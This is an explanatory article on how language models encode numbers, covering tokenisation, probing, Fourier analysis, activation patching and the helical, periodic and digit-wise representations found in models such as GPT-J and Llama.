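# How language models encode numbers: periodic, helical, digit-wise and magnitude representations

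## What does it mean for a language model to represent a number?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a large amount of text, which includes many numbers, such as prices, dates, scores and sums. Engineers chose the binary format in which an ordinary computer program stores the integer 37, but a language model develops its own representation of 37 during training, so researchers have had to work out what it is by measurement. They have found directions along which numbers increase, circles on which numbers return to the same point every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, a helix that combines such circles with a line, and separate circles for separate decimal digits.

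Each of these findings is a claim about representation, which has two requirements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's internal vectors that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on it. The two requirements need different experiments, because an observer may be able to read a number off a vector that the model never uses. Much of the disagreement over number encodings is about whether this is happening.

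### How numbers become tokens

Before a model receives any text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with an ID. The ID is only a label, so the model never receives a number as a quantity. For example, in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, the token "9" has ID 24 and the token "10" has ID 605 (Cacioli, 2026, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*).

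Tokenisers split numbers in different ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for every integer from 0 to 361, Pythia-6.9B for every integer up to 557, and Llama 3.1 8B for every integer up to 999. Llama's limit is 999 because its tokeniser splits runs of digits into groups of three. Other tokenisers build their vocabularies with an algorithm that favours frequent strings, which can produce less regular limits. Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 use one token per digit, so 347 becomes 3, 4, 7. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen 3 and Phi-3 as also using one token per digit, and GPT-4o as grouping digits by three.

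A tokenizer that groups digits can start from either end of the number. Grouping from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456, 7, so the token "123" stands for 1,230,000 here but for 123 in the number 123. Token counts that *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) collected in September 2026 fit this left-to-right scheme for two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Haiku 4.5, though the counts do not show the boundaries directly. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that groups from the right instead (1, 234, 567), so that each token keeps a fixed place value. This design follows *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), which found that the direction of grouping affects arithmetic accuracy and that the effect is smaller in larger models.

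The tokeniser also changes what a model has to learn. Given 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in one step. A model with one-digit tokens need only produce the 5 first and can leave the other digits for later steps. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of model learn different arithmetic tasks. Much of the research on number encodings uses single-token numbers, largely because it is convenient to have the whole number enter at one position.

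### From token to answer

Inside the model, each ID picks out a row of a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of coordinates that training has adjusted. It is also the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that token's position. Every layer then adds two contributions:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between positions. In the prompt "37 + 5 =", the vector at the equals sign initially contains no information about 37, so attention heads have to bring it in from the earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting entry (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at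 the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one, so a model that gets the sum right gives "42" the highest logit.

The phrase "the vector for 37" is imprecise because a model has one such vector in its embedding table and another after each layer. A structure in one of them may not survive into the next. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, look for structure in the output of GPT-J's first layer because earlier work had shown that this layer matters for numerical tasks.

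### Reading numbers out of vectors

The most direct tool is a linear probe. For a vector *h*, the probe computes *Wh* + *b*, and the researcher adjusts *W* and *b* until the output is as close as possible to a chosen target. The target might be the number itself, its remainder after division by 10, or a point on a circle that stands for one of its digits. Researchers need to test the probe on numbers they didn't use to fit it, because when a vector has thousands of coordinates, a linear formula can match almost any target on a hundred examples. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) fitted its probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Random guessing gets odd-or-even right half the time and the last digit right one time in ten, so *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores its probes with Cohen's kappa,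 which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100 per cent.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the number each vector represents. Given the vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, it first finds the direction with the most spread, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. In GPT-J, position along the first direction increases almost linearly with the number from 0 to 99. But because PCA ranks directions by spread, the directions containing a small circle can rank low even if that circle is very important to the model's computation.

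For repeating patterns the standard tool is the discrete Fourier transform. Applied to number vectors it runs along the number line, with no element of time. Take one coordinate of the vector and write down its value for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999. The result is a jagged curve, and the transform measures how much of each regular wave the curve contains. Fu and colleagues define it for all coordinates at once. With *e*(*n*) as the embedding of *n*, and *N* numbers in all,

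F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · e^(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

where the frequency ν is one divided by the period *T*, and the complex exponential is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine together. Squaring the size of F(ν) in every coordinate and adding up gives the power at that frequency. A Fourier spike at period 10 is a peak in power at ν = 1/10 compared with the frequencies around it. The transform tests only frequencies that are whole multiples of 1/*N*, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark dropped 361 from GPT-J's range and worked with the 360 numbers from 0 to 359 or so: 360 has many divisors, and each divisor is a period with a frequency of its own.

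### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on their simplest network still recovered the tense of new sentences 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.4 per cent for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, starting from random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

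In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) recovered a circular representation of the months from Llama 3.1 8B, but the model did not use it to work out which month comes six months after August.

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to intervene on its activations. The basic method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes. For example, a researcher can run the model on "37 + 5 =" and save the vector at the token "37" in some layer, then run it on "62 + 5 =" and replace the vector at "62" in that layer with the saved one. If the logit of "42" rises sharply, the saved vector contained what the model needed to treat the first number as 37. The researcher can also patch in an approximation of the saved vector, such as the nearest point on a fitted helix. If "42" still has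 the highest logit, the approximation kept the information the model needed for the sum.

Pasting a vector from a correct run into an altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while pasting the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, breaking one of them changes nothing. A patching result is also evidence only about the kind of prompt that produced it.

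Patching a whole vector replaces everything in it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for the few directions that hold one particular variable. The paper's toy example shows why testing single neurons can miss a variable. A network with two hidden neurons computes "A and B", but its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If the first neuron stood for A, copying its value from a run where both inputs are true into a run where only B is true would flip the answer to true. The answer stays false, but it does flip if the rotation is undone before the swap.

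In a real model nobody knows the rotation, so the method learns it. It adjusts a set of *k* perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, while the model itself stays fixed. Each trial replaces the original vector *h*ₒ with

h = hₒ + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀhₒ)

where *h*_c comes from the other prompt. Only the *k* coordinates along the chosen directions change. Training pushes *R* towards directions for which the swap alters the output exactly as a hypothesis predicts, for instance by replacing the first number of a sum and leaving the second alone. The share of fresh trials in which it does so is the interchange intervention accuracy, and directions that score well on it form a causal subspace.

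### The number 37 in three encodings

Suppose a model has to hold 37, in a task that involves only the numbers 0 to 99.

If a model represents numbers on a line, 37 is the point 37 steps from zero along some direction. The steps need not be equal, and on a logarithmic scale they would shrink as the numbers grow. Numbers on a line are easy to compare, since 37 comes before 52. Telling odd from even is hard, because the two alternate along the line and no single cut separates them. Small errors can also change the number. An error of 2 per cent moves 37 to 37.74, which rounds to 38. A smaller percentage error is enough to change a larger number. Levy and Geva give the example of 120, which an error of 1 per cent can turn into 121.

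A digit-wise representation encodes 37 as the pair (3, 7). This makes the number easy to copy, especially for a model that writes one digit per token, and the last digit determines the remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10. Comparing two such numbers takes more work, because the tens must be compared first, then the units if the tens are equal. A 2 per cent error in each digit of 37 gives 3.06 and 7.14, which still round to 3 and 7. If an error is large enough to change a digit, its effect depends on the digit's place, so raising the tens digit by one turns 37 into 47.

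A number *n* sits at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T* on a circle with period *T*, so its position depends only on the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*.

| Period | Remainder of 37 | Angle of 37 | Also at this point | Gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | every odd number | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17 … | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 7, 17, 27 … | 36° |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | 137, 237 … | 3.6° |

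A number's angle on a circle gives its remainder after division by the period, but makes numbers harder to compare. With period 10, 37 is at 252° and 52 is at 72°, and those angles don't show which number is larger. The period-100 circle keeps 0 to 99 in order, except that 99 is next to 0.

If the angle on every circle has an error of 10°, the first three readings are still correct, because even on the period-10 circle a point has to move more than 18° before another remainder is closer. The period-100 reading shifts from 37 to nearly 40. That is still close enough to identify the number, because the period-10 circle gives a last digit of 7, and the number nearest 40 that ends in 7 is 37.

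A model can use several of these forms at once. The line takes one coordinate and each circle takes two, so a line and four circles use only nine of the thousands of coordinates in a typical vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark found both a linear trend and periodic waves in the same GPT-J vectors. Levy and Geva argue that models represent numbers digit by digit, but they allow that other, redundant representations may exist alongside their digit circles.

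The forms also overlap. A circle for the units digit and a period-10 circle both put 37 at 252°, so a probe that finds one has found the other. The tens digit better distinguishes digit-wise from periodic representations, because a digit circle puts every number from 30 to 39 at 108°, while a period-100 circle moves steadily from 108° at 30 to 140.4° at 39. If two forms both encode the last digit, erasing one may leave the model's answer unchanged even though the model normally uses both.

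## Which periods appear in number vectors, and what does a spike in the spectrum prove?

The power spectrum of a model's number embeddings e(0), …, e(N − 1) gives the power ‖F(1/T)‖² at each period *T*. Zhou, Fu and colleagues computed this spectrum for GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). The model's tokeniser has a single token for every integer from 0 to 520, so the transform gives the power at periods 520/*k* for whole numbers *k*. Among the shorter periods, 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 had far more power than the rest.

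This copy of GPT-2-XL had received extra training on addition, which might have produced the pattern, but Zhou and colleagues found similar spectra in the embeddings of several other pretrained models. Feucht and colleagues found periodic signals deeper inside a model too. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sums to complete and fitted probes to its hidden states for every period from 1 to 150. The signals were clear at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and strong but more diffuse at longer periods.

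### Why decimal notation favours these periods

The last digit repeats every ten numbers, so anything that depends only on the last digit does too. The Fourier transform of such a pattern is zero except at whole multiples of the frequency 1/10, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The split of power among these periods depends on the pattern. The alternation of odd and even numbers has all its power at period 2, while a pattern that marks multiples of five has its power at periods 5 and 2.5.

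A wave with period 2.5 completes two cycles in five steps, so on whole numbers it repeats every 5. A model needs both this wave and the period-5 wave to give each remainder mod 5 an arbitrary value. The remaining period in the family, 3.33, is not among the embedding peaks that Zhou and colleagues list, but a peak near 3.3 did appear in the outputs of GPT-2-XL's layers when they trained it on multiplication.

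### Reading exact values with sinusoidal probes

A spectrum describes all the numbers together, so it doesn't show whether a single vector is enough to identify its number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe to test this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. This is hard because a model has exactly one embedding for 42. If the researchers hold out that vector for testing, an ordinary classifier has no example of 42 to learn from.

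Their solution was to give the probe a fixed code for every number in advance. The code *s*ᵢ for the number *i* is a list of sines and cosines of *i* at many frequencies. For an embedding *x*, the probe gives each candidate number the score

score(i) = (W_out sᵢ) · (W_in x)

and picks the number with the highest score. Training adjusts the two matrices, which bring the code and the embedding into a shared space of 100 dimensions. Since the code for 42 follows from the same formula as all the others, the probe can recognise 42 without ever having seen its vector.

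Kadlčík and colleagues compared this sinusoidal probe with three alternatives: a straight-line fit to the number, a fit on a logarithmic scale, and a probe of the same design that used binary digits instead of waves. They tested the probes on the embeddings of 0 to 999 from Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each of 20 rounds, they held out a twentieth of the numbers for testing, and the probe chose among all 1,000 candidates. The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate and was nearly perfect on most models. On the smallest Llama 3 model, its only errors were on 0, 4, 977 and 999. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers, so its flexibility alone does not explain its success.

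There is also modest evidence that the model uses this pattern, though it comes from one small experiment on one model. When the researchers adjusted the four misread embeddings until the probe read them correctly, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent.

OLMo 2 32B is a clear exception. Its number embeddings barely resemble waves and the sinusoidal probe decodes them poorly, yet it got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, fewer than any smaller OLMo 2 model in the comparison. So accurate addition doesn't require a sinusoidal embedding table. Later layers might still build a periodic form, but the follow-up study that examined later layers left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits.

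The follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), moved from isolated tokens to numbers in ordinary sentences, using around 700,000 passages with times, medical measurements, recipe quantities and arithmetic. The researchers fitted a separate probe to each layer of six models and tested it on numbers held out from training. They also designed a stricter probe, where each feature is a single sine wave and training sets its frequency, phase and amplitude. Both sinusoidal probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in most cases tested.

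The weak results came mainly from the first and last layers, where information about the number is spread thinly over many features that also carry other information about the text. The format is stable across the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted to one middle layer also worked on the others. Probes trained only on bare mathematical prompts did badly on ordinary sentences, while probes trained on sentences worked on both.

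Štefánik and colleagues also found that the number embeddings of all eight models they compared had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little. Other word pieces did not show this agreement, which makes the similarity between the models' number embeddings hard to dismiss.

### Spikes in plain word counts

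Fu and colleagues showed in April 2026 that Fourier spikes alone are not enough to conclude that a language model has learned the remainders of numbers. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including Mamba, which is not a Transformer, and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that occur near it.

They also found the same spikes in the spectrum without a model, when they replaced each number's embedding with the number's frequency in a training corpus.

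Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed 1.7 million occurrences of numbers in a large collection of British English. Round numbers were more common than other numbers of similar size, partly because people round, as when a speaker describes an audience of 99 as 100. A graph of how often each number appears therefore has bumps at the multiples of ten, which produce a Fourier spike at period ten.

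However, it is hard to infer a number's last digit from how common the number is. That information might help distinguish 40 from its neighbours, but it helps little in distinguishing a number that ends in 3 from one that ends in 7. Embeddings that recorded only how common each number is would therefore have the spikes but not separable remainders.

### What the power at a period measures

Fu and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Sort the numbers 0 to *N* − 1 into *T* classes by their remainder *r* on division by *T*, where *T* divides *N*. Call the classes C_r, the average embedding in each class μ_r, and the average of all the embeddings μ. Two matrices describe how the vectors spread out:

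S_B = (1/T) · Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) · Σ_r Σ_{n in C_r} (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

The between-class scatter S_B measures how far apart the class averages lie. The within-class scatter S_W measures how far the vectors of individual numbers lie from the average of their own class. For *T* = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a class, and S_W is small if their vectors lie close together.

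Next, add up the power at all the frequencies that fit a pattern of length *T*:

Φ_T = Σ ‖F(ℓ/T)‖², summed over ℓ = 1, …, T − 1

For *T* = 10, this covers the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The proof uses the identity Φ_T = N · Tr(S_B), where the trace Tr adds up the scatter over all coordinates. The power therefore depends only on the distances between class averages, not on the scatter within classes.

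The theorem has two parts:

- Where Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide, so S_B is zero too and a linear probe for the remainder can do no better than guessing.
- For any *T* ≥ 2, any *C* > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > *C* for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/*T* + ε.

Remainders can't be perfectly separated without some power at the period, and no amount of power guarantees that they are separable. The stronger claim that a probe can't even beat chance without this power holds for probes fitted by logistic regression, the standard method and the one the paper uses. But a cut placed by hand can beat chance even when the class averages coincide. For example, suppose 0 and 2 are at position 0, 1 is at position −1 and 3 is at position 1. The odd and even averages are both 0, yet a cut at 0.5 sorts three of the four numbers correctly.

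### A worked example

To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues place every number on a single line. Write *n* = *r* + *mT*, where *r* is the remainder and *m* counts the full blocks of *T* below *n*, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

With *T* = 10 and the numbers 0 to 99, *r* is the last digit and *m* is the tens digit, so 37 has *r* = 7 and *m* = 3. Fix *A* = 1 and vary *B*:

| B | Position of 37 | Position of 38 | Position of 47 | Φ₁₀ | S_B / S_W | Best linear accuracy |
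|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.03 | 8.03 | 7.04 | 825 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 825 | 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 37 | 38 | 47 | 825 | 0.01 | 19% |

When *B* is 0.01, all numbers that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.09 and all that end in 8 lie between 8 and 8.09, so nine cuts separate the ten classes perfectly.

When *B* is 1, each number's position is the sum of its digits. The numbers 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73, 82 and 91 all sit at position 10, and each ends in a different digit. A probe must give all nine the same answer, so at most one can be right. With only 19 positions, from 0 to 18, the probe can get at most 19 of the 100 numbers right. This limit doesn't show in the spectrum, where the power at period 10 is exactly what it was before and about 80 times the power at the nearest frequencies in the transform.

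When *B* is 10, the formula gives e(n) = n, the ordinary number line, and the last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten stretches, each with a single label. Within a stretch, each full run of ten digits contains one correct answer, and the nine boundaries can add at most nine more, so accuracy on the numbers 0 to 99 is at most (10 + 9)/100, or 19 per cent. For the numbers 0 to 999, the limit falls to (100 + 9)/1,000, or 10.9 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The power at period 10 no longer stands out from nearby frequencies, so the digit-sum case is the better warning for anyone looking for spikes.

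Changing *B* does not affect Φ₁₀. Every class contains the same tens digits, so all ten averages shift by the same amount and the distances between them stay the same.

### Scatter in many dimensions

Real embeddings have many coordinates, so the direction of the scatter matters as well as its size. If the last digit set the position along one axis and the tens digit set it along another at right angles, a probe could read the first axis and ignore the second, however large *B* became. The counterexample works because both terms share a line. For vectors, the usual measure is Fisher's discriminant, the best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter along any direction *v*:

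λ = max over v of (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

The power spectrum can't determine this ratio, because it sums power over all coordinates and discards the directions. Fu and colleagues calculate that, for a given power and smallest scatter within the classes, λ can vary by a factor of up to (*T* − 1) · cond(S_W), where cond(S_W) is the scatter in the noisiest direction divided by that in the quietest.

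They then tested whether this happens in trained networks by training three architectures, with up to about 300 million parameters each, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The three were a Transformer, an LSTM, and Gated DeltaNet. The last two are recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running summary of it. Gated DeltaNet is recent, and the LSTM is much older. All three architectures developed clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

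At *T* = 10, the probes reached a Cohen's kappa of 85 per cent on the Transformer and 78 per cent on Gated DeltaNet, but stayed at chance on the LSTM. A kappa of 85 per cent means that the probe predicted the last digit correctly about 87 per cent of the time. At *T* = 2, kappa was 96 per cent for the Transformer and 95 per cent for Gated DeltaNet, and the LSTM was again at chance.

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its Fisher discriminant was about a hundred times smaller. Its condition number was 8,569, so for *T* = 10 the spectrum only narrows λ to a range of about 77,000. Its spectrum also closely resembled that of the raw word counts, so its embeddings may record little more than how common each number is.

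When Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a Transformer, the condition number fell to 1,048 and kappa at *T* = 10 rose from chance to 39. This supports the scatter explanation. The data, tokeniser and optimiser also affect separability.

### Which remainders are separable

The same probe gives very different results for different divisors. The table shows kappa, in per cent, for the 300-million-parameter Transformer and for three larger pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested. Values slightly below zero are within the range of chance.

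| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 300M | 96.1 | near chance | 34.9 | 63.5 | near chance | near chance | 85.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 99.8 | −10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

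Decimal notation explains much of this. The last digit fixes the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, and the last two digits fix the remainder mod 4. Remainders mod 3 and 9 depend on the sum of all the digits, and remainders mod 7 follow no comparably simple rule. In the small Transformer, accuracy on remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 stays near chance, but Llama 3 8B has separable remainders mod 3, and DeepSeek-V3 does well on all three.

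The probe results in the GPT-2 XL row show that the model's embeddings separate numbers by their remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which the spikes that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 could not have shown.

A low kappa does not show that the embeddings lack the information needed to work out a remainder. Kadlčík and colleagues could read the exact value of nearly every number from Llama 3 embeddings, and that value determines the remainder mod 7. Yet a linear probe for that remainder does no better than guessing on Llama 3 8B. The sinusoidal probe identifies the number by comparing the vector with 1,000 codes, so the division by 7 still has to be done outside the model. The linear probe works only if numbers with different remainders already lie in separate regions of the embedding space, and in Llama 3 8B they do not.

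## What is the number helix, and how well does it fit?

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the periodic waves and the linear trend in GPT-J's number vectors into one formula, the generalised helix. They tested it by replacing the model's own vectors with the formula's output.

### One line and four circles

For a number *a*, the formula predicts the vector

h(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number:

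B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

For 37 the list is

B(37) = [37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68, 0.73]

The matrix *C* has nine columns, each a direction in the residual stream. The predicted vector for 37 is 37 times the first column, minus the second, plus multiples of the other seven. A given number has the same multipliers in every model and layer, so only *C* is fitted.

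With a single period, the list contains *a*, a cosine and a sine, which trace a helix in three dimensions, like a spring. If the period is 10, each turn contains ten numbers, and 17 sits directly above 7. A second period adds another cosine and sine but shares the linear entry *a*, which makes five dimensions, too many to draw. Kantamneni and Tegmark use a separate two-dimensional plot for each period and another plot for the linear part.

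The period-2 "circle" is just two points, because sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a and cos(πa) alternates between 1 and −1. Only eight of the formula's nine terms therefore contribute.

A simpler related shape does fit in three dimensions. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a model that learned to multiply. Its vectors for the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. The formula for these vectors uses periods 2, 5 and 10, with a constant in place of the linear term. The period-5 terms produce the pentagons, and the period-2 term separates them.

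Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in GPT-J's spectrum. The spectrum also had a lot of power at long periods, but they were reasonably wary of it, since a linear trend also produces power at the longest periods. Choosing 100 therefore took more judgement, and they did so partly because people write numbers in base 10. They included the linear term because it was not clear how a model could use circles alone to judge which of two numbers is greater.

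### How they fitted it

The fit uses the addition prompts *a* + *b* with both numbers from 0 to 99. For each layer:

1. Collect the residual stream vector at the token for *a*.
2. Use PCA to reduce each vector to 100 coordinates.
3. Use linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict those 100 coordinates from B(a).
4. Reverse the PCA step, which turns the coefficients into the full-sized matrix *C*.

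The PCA step loses essentially no information. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at *a* doesn't depend on *b*. Each layer therefore has only 100 distinct vectors, which 100 coordinates can represent exactly. The simplification happens in the regression, which fits each coordinate's values across the 100 numbers with nine coefficients.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted smaller helices, trying every combination of one to four periods and keeping the one that worked best in the model. In Pythia-6.9B, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100.

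The fit can also be reversed by multiplying a real vector by the pseudo-inverse of *C*, which gives the vector's position on the line and on each circle. In GPT-J, the columns of *C* are mostly at right angles to one another, and circles with longer periods tend to be larger.

### Patching in the fitted vector

To find out whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark turned to activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the vector at that number with the helix's approximation of the vector for *a*, and recorded how far the logit of the sum *a* + *b* rose:

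gain = logit of *a* + *b* after patching − logit of *a* + *b* without patching

They averaged the gain over 100 pairs of prompts, using only prompts the model could answer. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 possible sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

For comparison, they patched in the real vector for *a*, which shows the most that any approximation could be expected to recover. They also tried three other approximations: the circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial with terms from *a* to *a*⁹. The table gives the gain in GPT-J at the best layer for each method, on addition and five other tasks.

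| Task | Full vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

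On addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the gain from the full vector, against 74 per cent for PCA and 37 per cent for the polynomial. The first nine principal components reproduce the vectors at least as closely as any other nine directions. The helix therefore reproduces the vectors less closely than PCA but works better in their place for addition, so the variation it leaves out must matter little for that task. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so the number of terms can't explain the helix's advantage.

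The helix does even better on subtraction, where it recovers 95 per cent of the full gain. But it does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On integer division it only matches the polynomial, perhaps because the answer changes just once every five numbers and a smooth curve can follow it fairly well. The equation result is more surprising, because the answer is *a* itself, yet the helix recovers only 68 per cent of the gain. GPT-J's vectors therefore seem to contain something outside the helix that is useful for repeating a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that further structure may matter for tasks other than addition. We can learn little from the parity row, because even the full vector raises the logit by less than 1.

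The helix and the circles also fit better than the other approximations in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B for most numbers of terms. In GPT-J, the fit is much better after the first layer than on the raw embeddings, which suggests that the first layer does much to put numbers into this form.

### Could any flexible formula have done this?

A formula with nine terms might match 100 numbers by luck, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix again with the numbers in random order. Patching in the shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the answer. They also fitted the helix and the circles on 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the predictions for the other 20 per cent. Both still beat PCA. The results also held for the second number in the sum.

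These tests show that the helix is nearly sufficient for addition. Removing only the helix directions from GPT-J's vectors tests whether the helix is also necessary. Doing so damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the numbers lie along a continuous curve or are just separate points. They fitted a helix to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, 23 and so on fell. Each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. This is weaker evidence than the rest because the helix in this test had only the period 100. The test doesn't show whether the circles with shorter periods are continuous in any useful sense, and the period-2 feature can't be, because it has only two positions.

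### The break at 100

All of this applies to numbers below 100. Across the range 0 to 360, GPT-J's first principal component jumps sharply at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The formula would also be poorly suited to three-digit numbers because all four of its periods divide 100, so 37 and 137 share the same point on every circle and only the linear term separates them.

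The evidence for period 2 also depends on how many numbers go into the spectrum. The peak is clear with the 360 numbers from 0 to 359 but disappears when one more is added. This is partly because, with an odd number of points, the transform doesn't test period 2 exactly, and the power of an odd-even pattern spreads over nearby frequencies. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a limitation of their Fourier analysis. They keep period 2 because it helps in the patching tests and because many of the neurons involved in addition respond to it.

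### Is it really a helix?

Adding the line to the circles raises the gain on addition from 6.83 to 7.21, an increase of less than 5 per cent of the full vector's gain. On the other tasks, the line adds between 0.2 and 0.5, except on parity, where it makes no real difference. The circles therefore capture most of what matters for explaining how GPT-J adds.

However, the comparison probably understates the linear term's contribution, because a fit without that term can still capture much of the linear trend through the circles. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a sine wave with period 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself, so it can account for about 60 per cent of a straight line's variance. The two also overlap in the fitted helix, where their directions are the only pair of columns clearly not at right angles.

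A preliminary test by Kantamneni and Tegmark gives another reason to doubt that GPT-J relies much on the line to add. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors, added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on it, and took the nearest number as the answer. The line fitted very well, with an R² of 0.997, but this method got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

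Later researchers have often left out the helix's linear term. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, reprints the GPT-J plots as evidence that models represent numbers on circles. It treats the need for small circles beside the period-100 one as an open question, and suggests that they make up for its imprecision. Feucht and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.1 8B also have no linear term, though steering the model with them required enlarging the circles tenfold.

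The linear term might still matter for tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test. They originally included it because of tasks that involve deciding which of two numbers is larger, but none of the six tasks in the table is of that kind. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, studied comparison in a very small model with a single attention layer, which reads numbers from 1 to 1,000 and reports the largest so far. Training produced a curved arrangement stretched along one main direction, and position along that direction rose almost steadily with the number.

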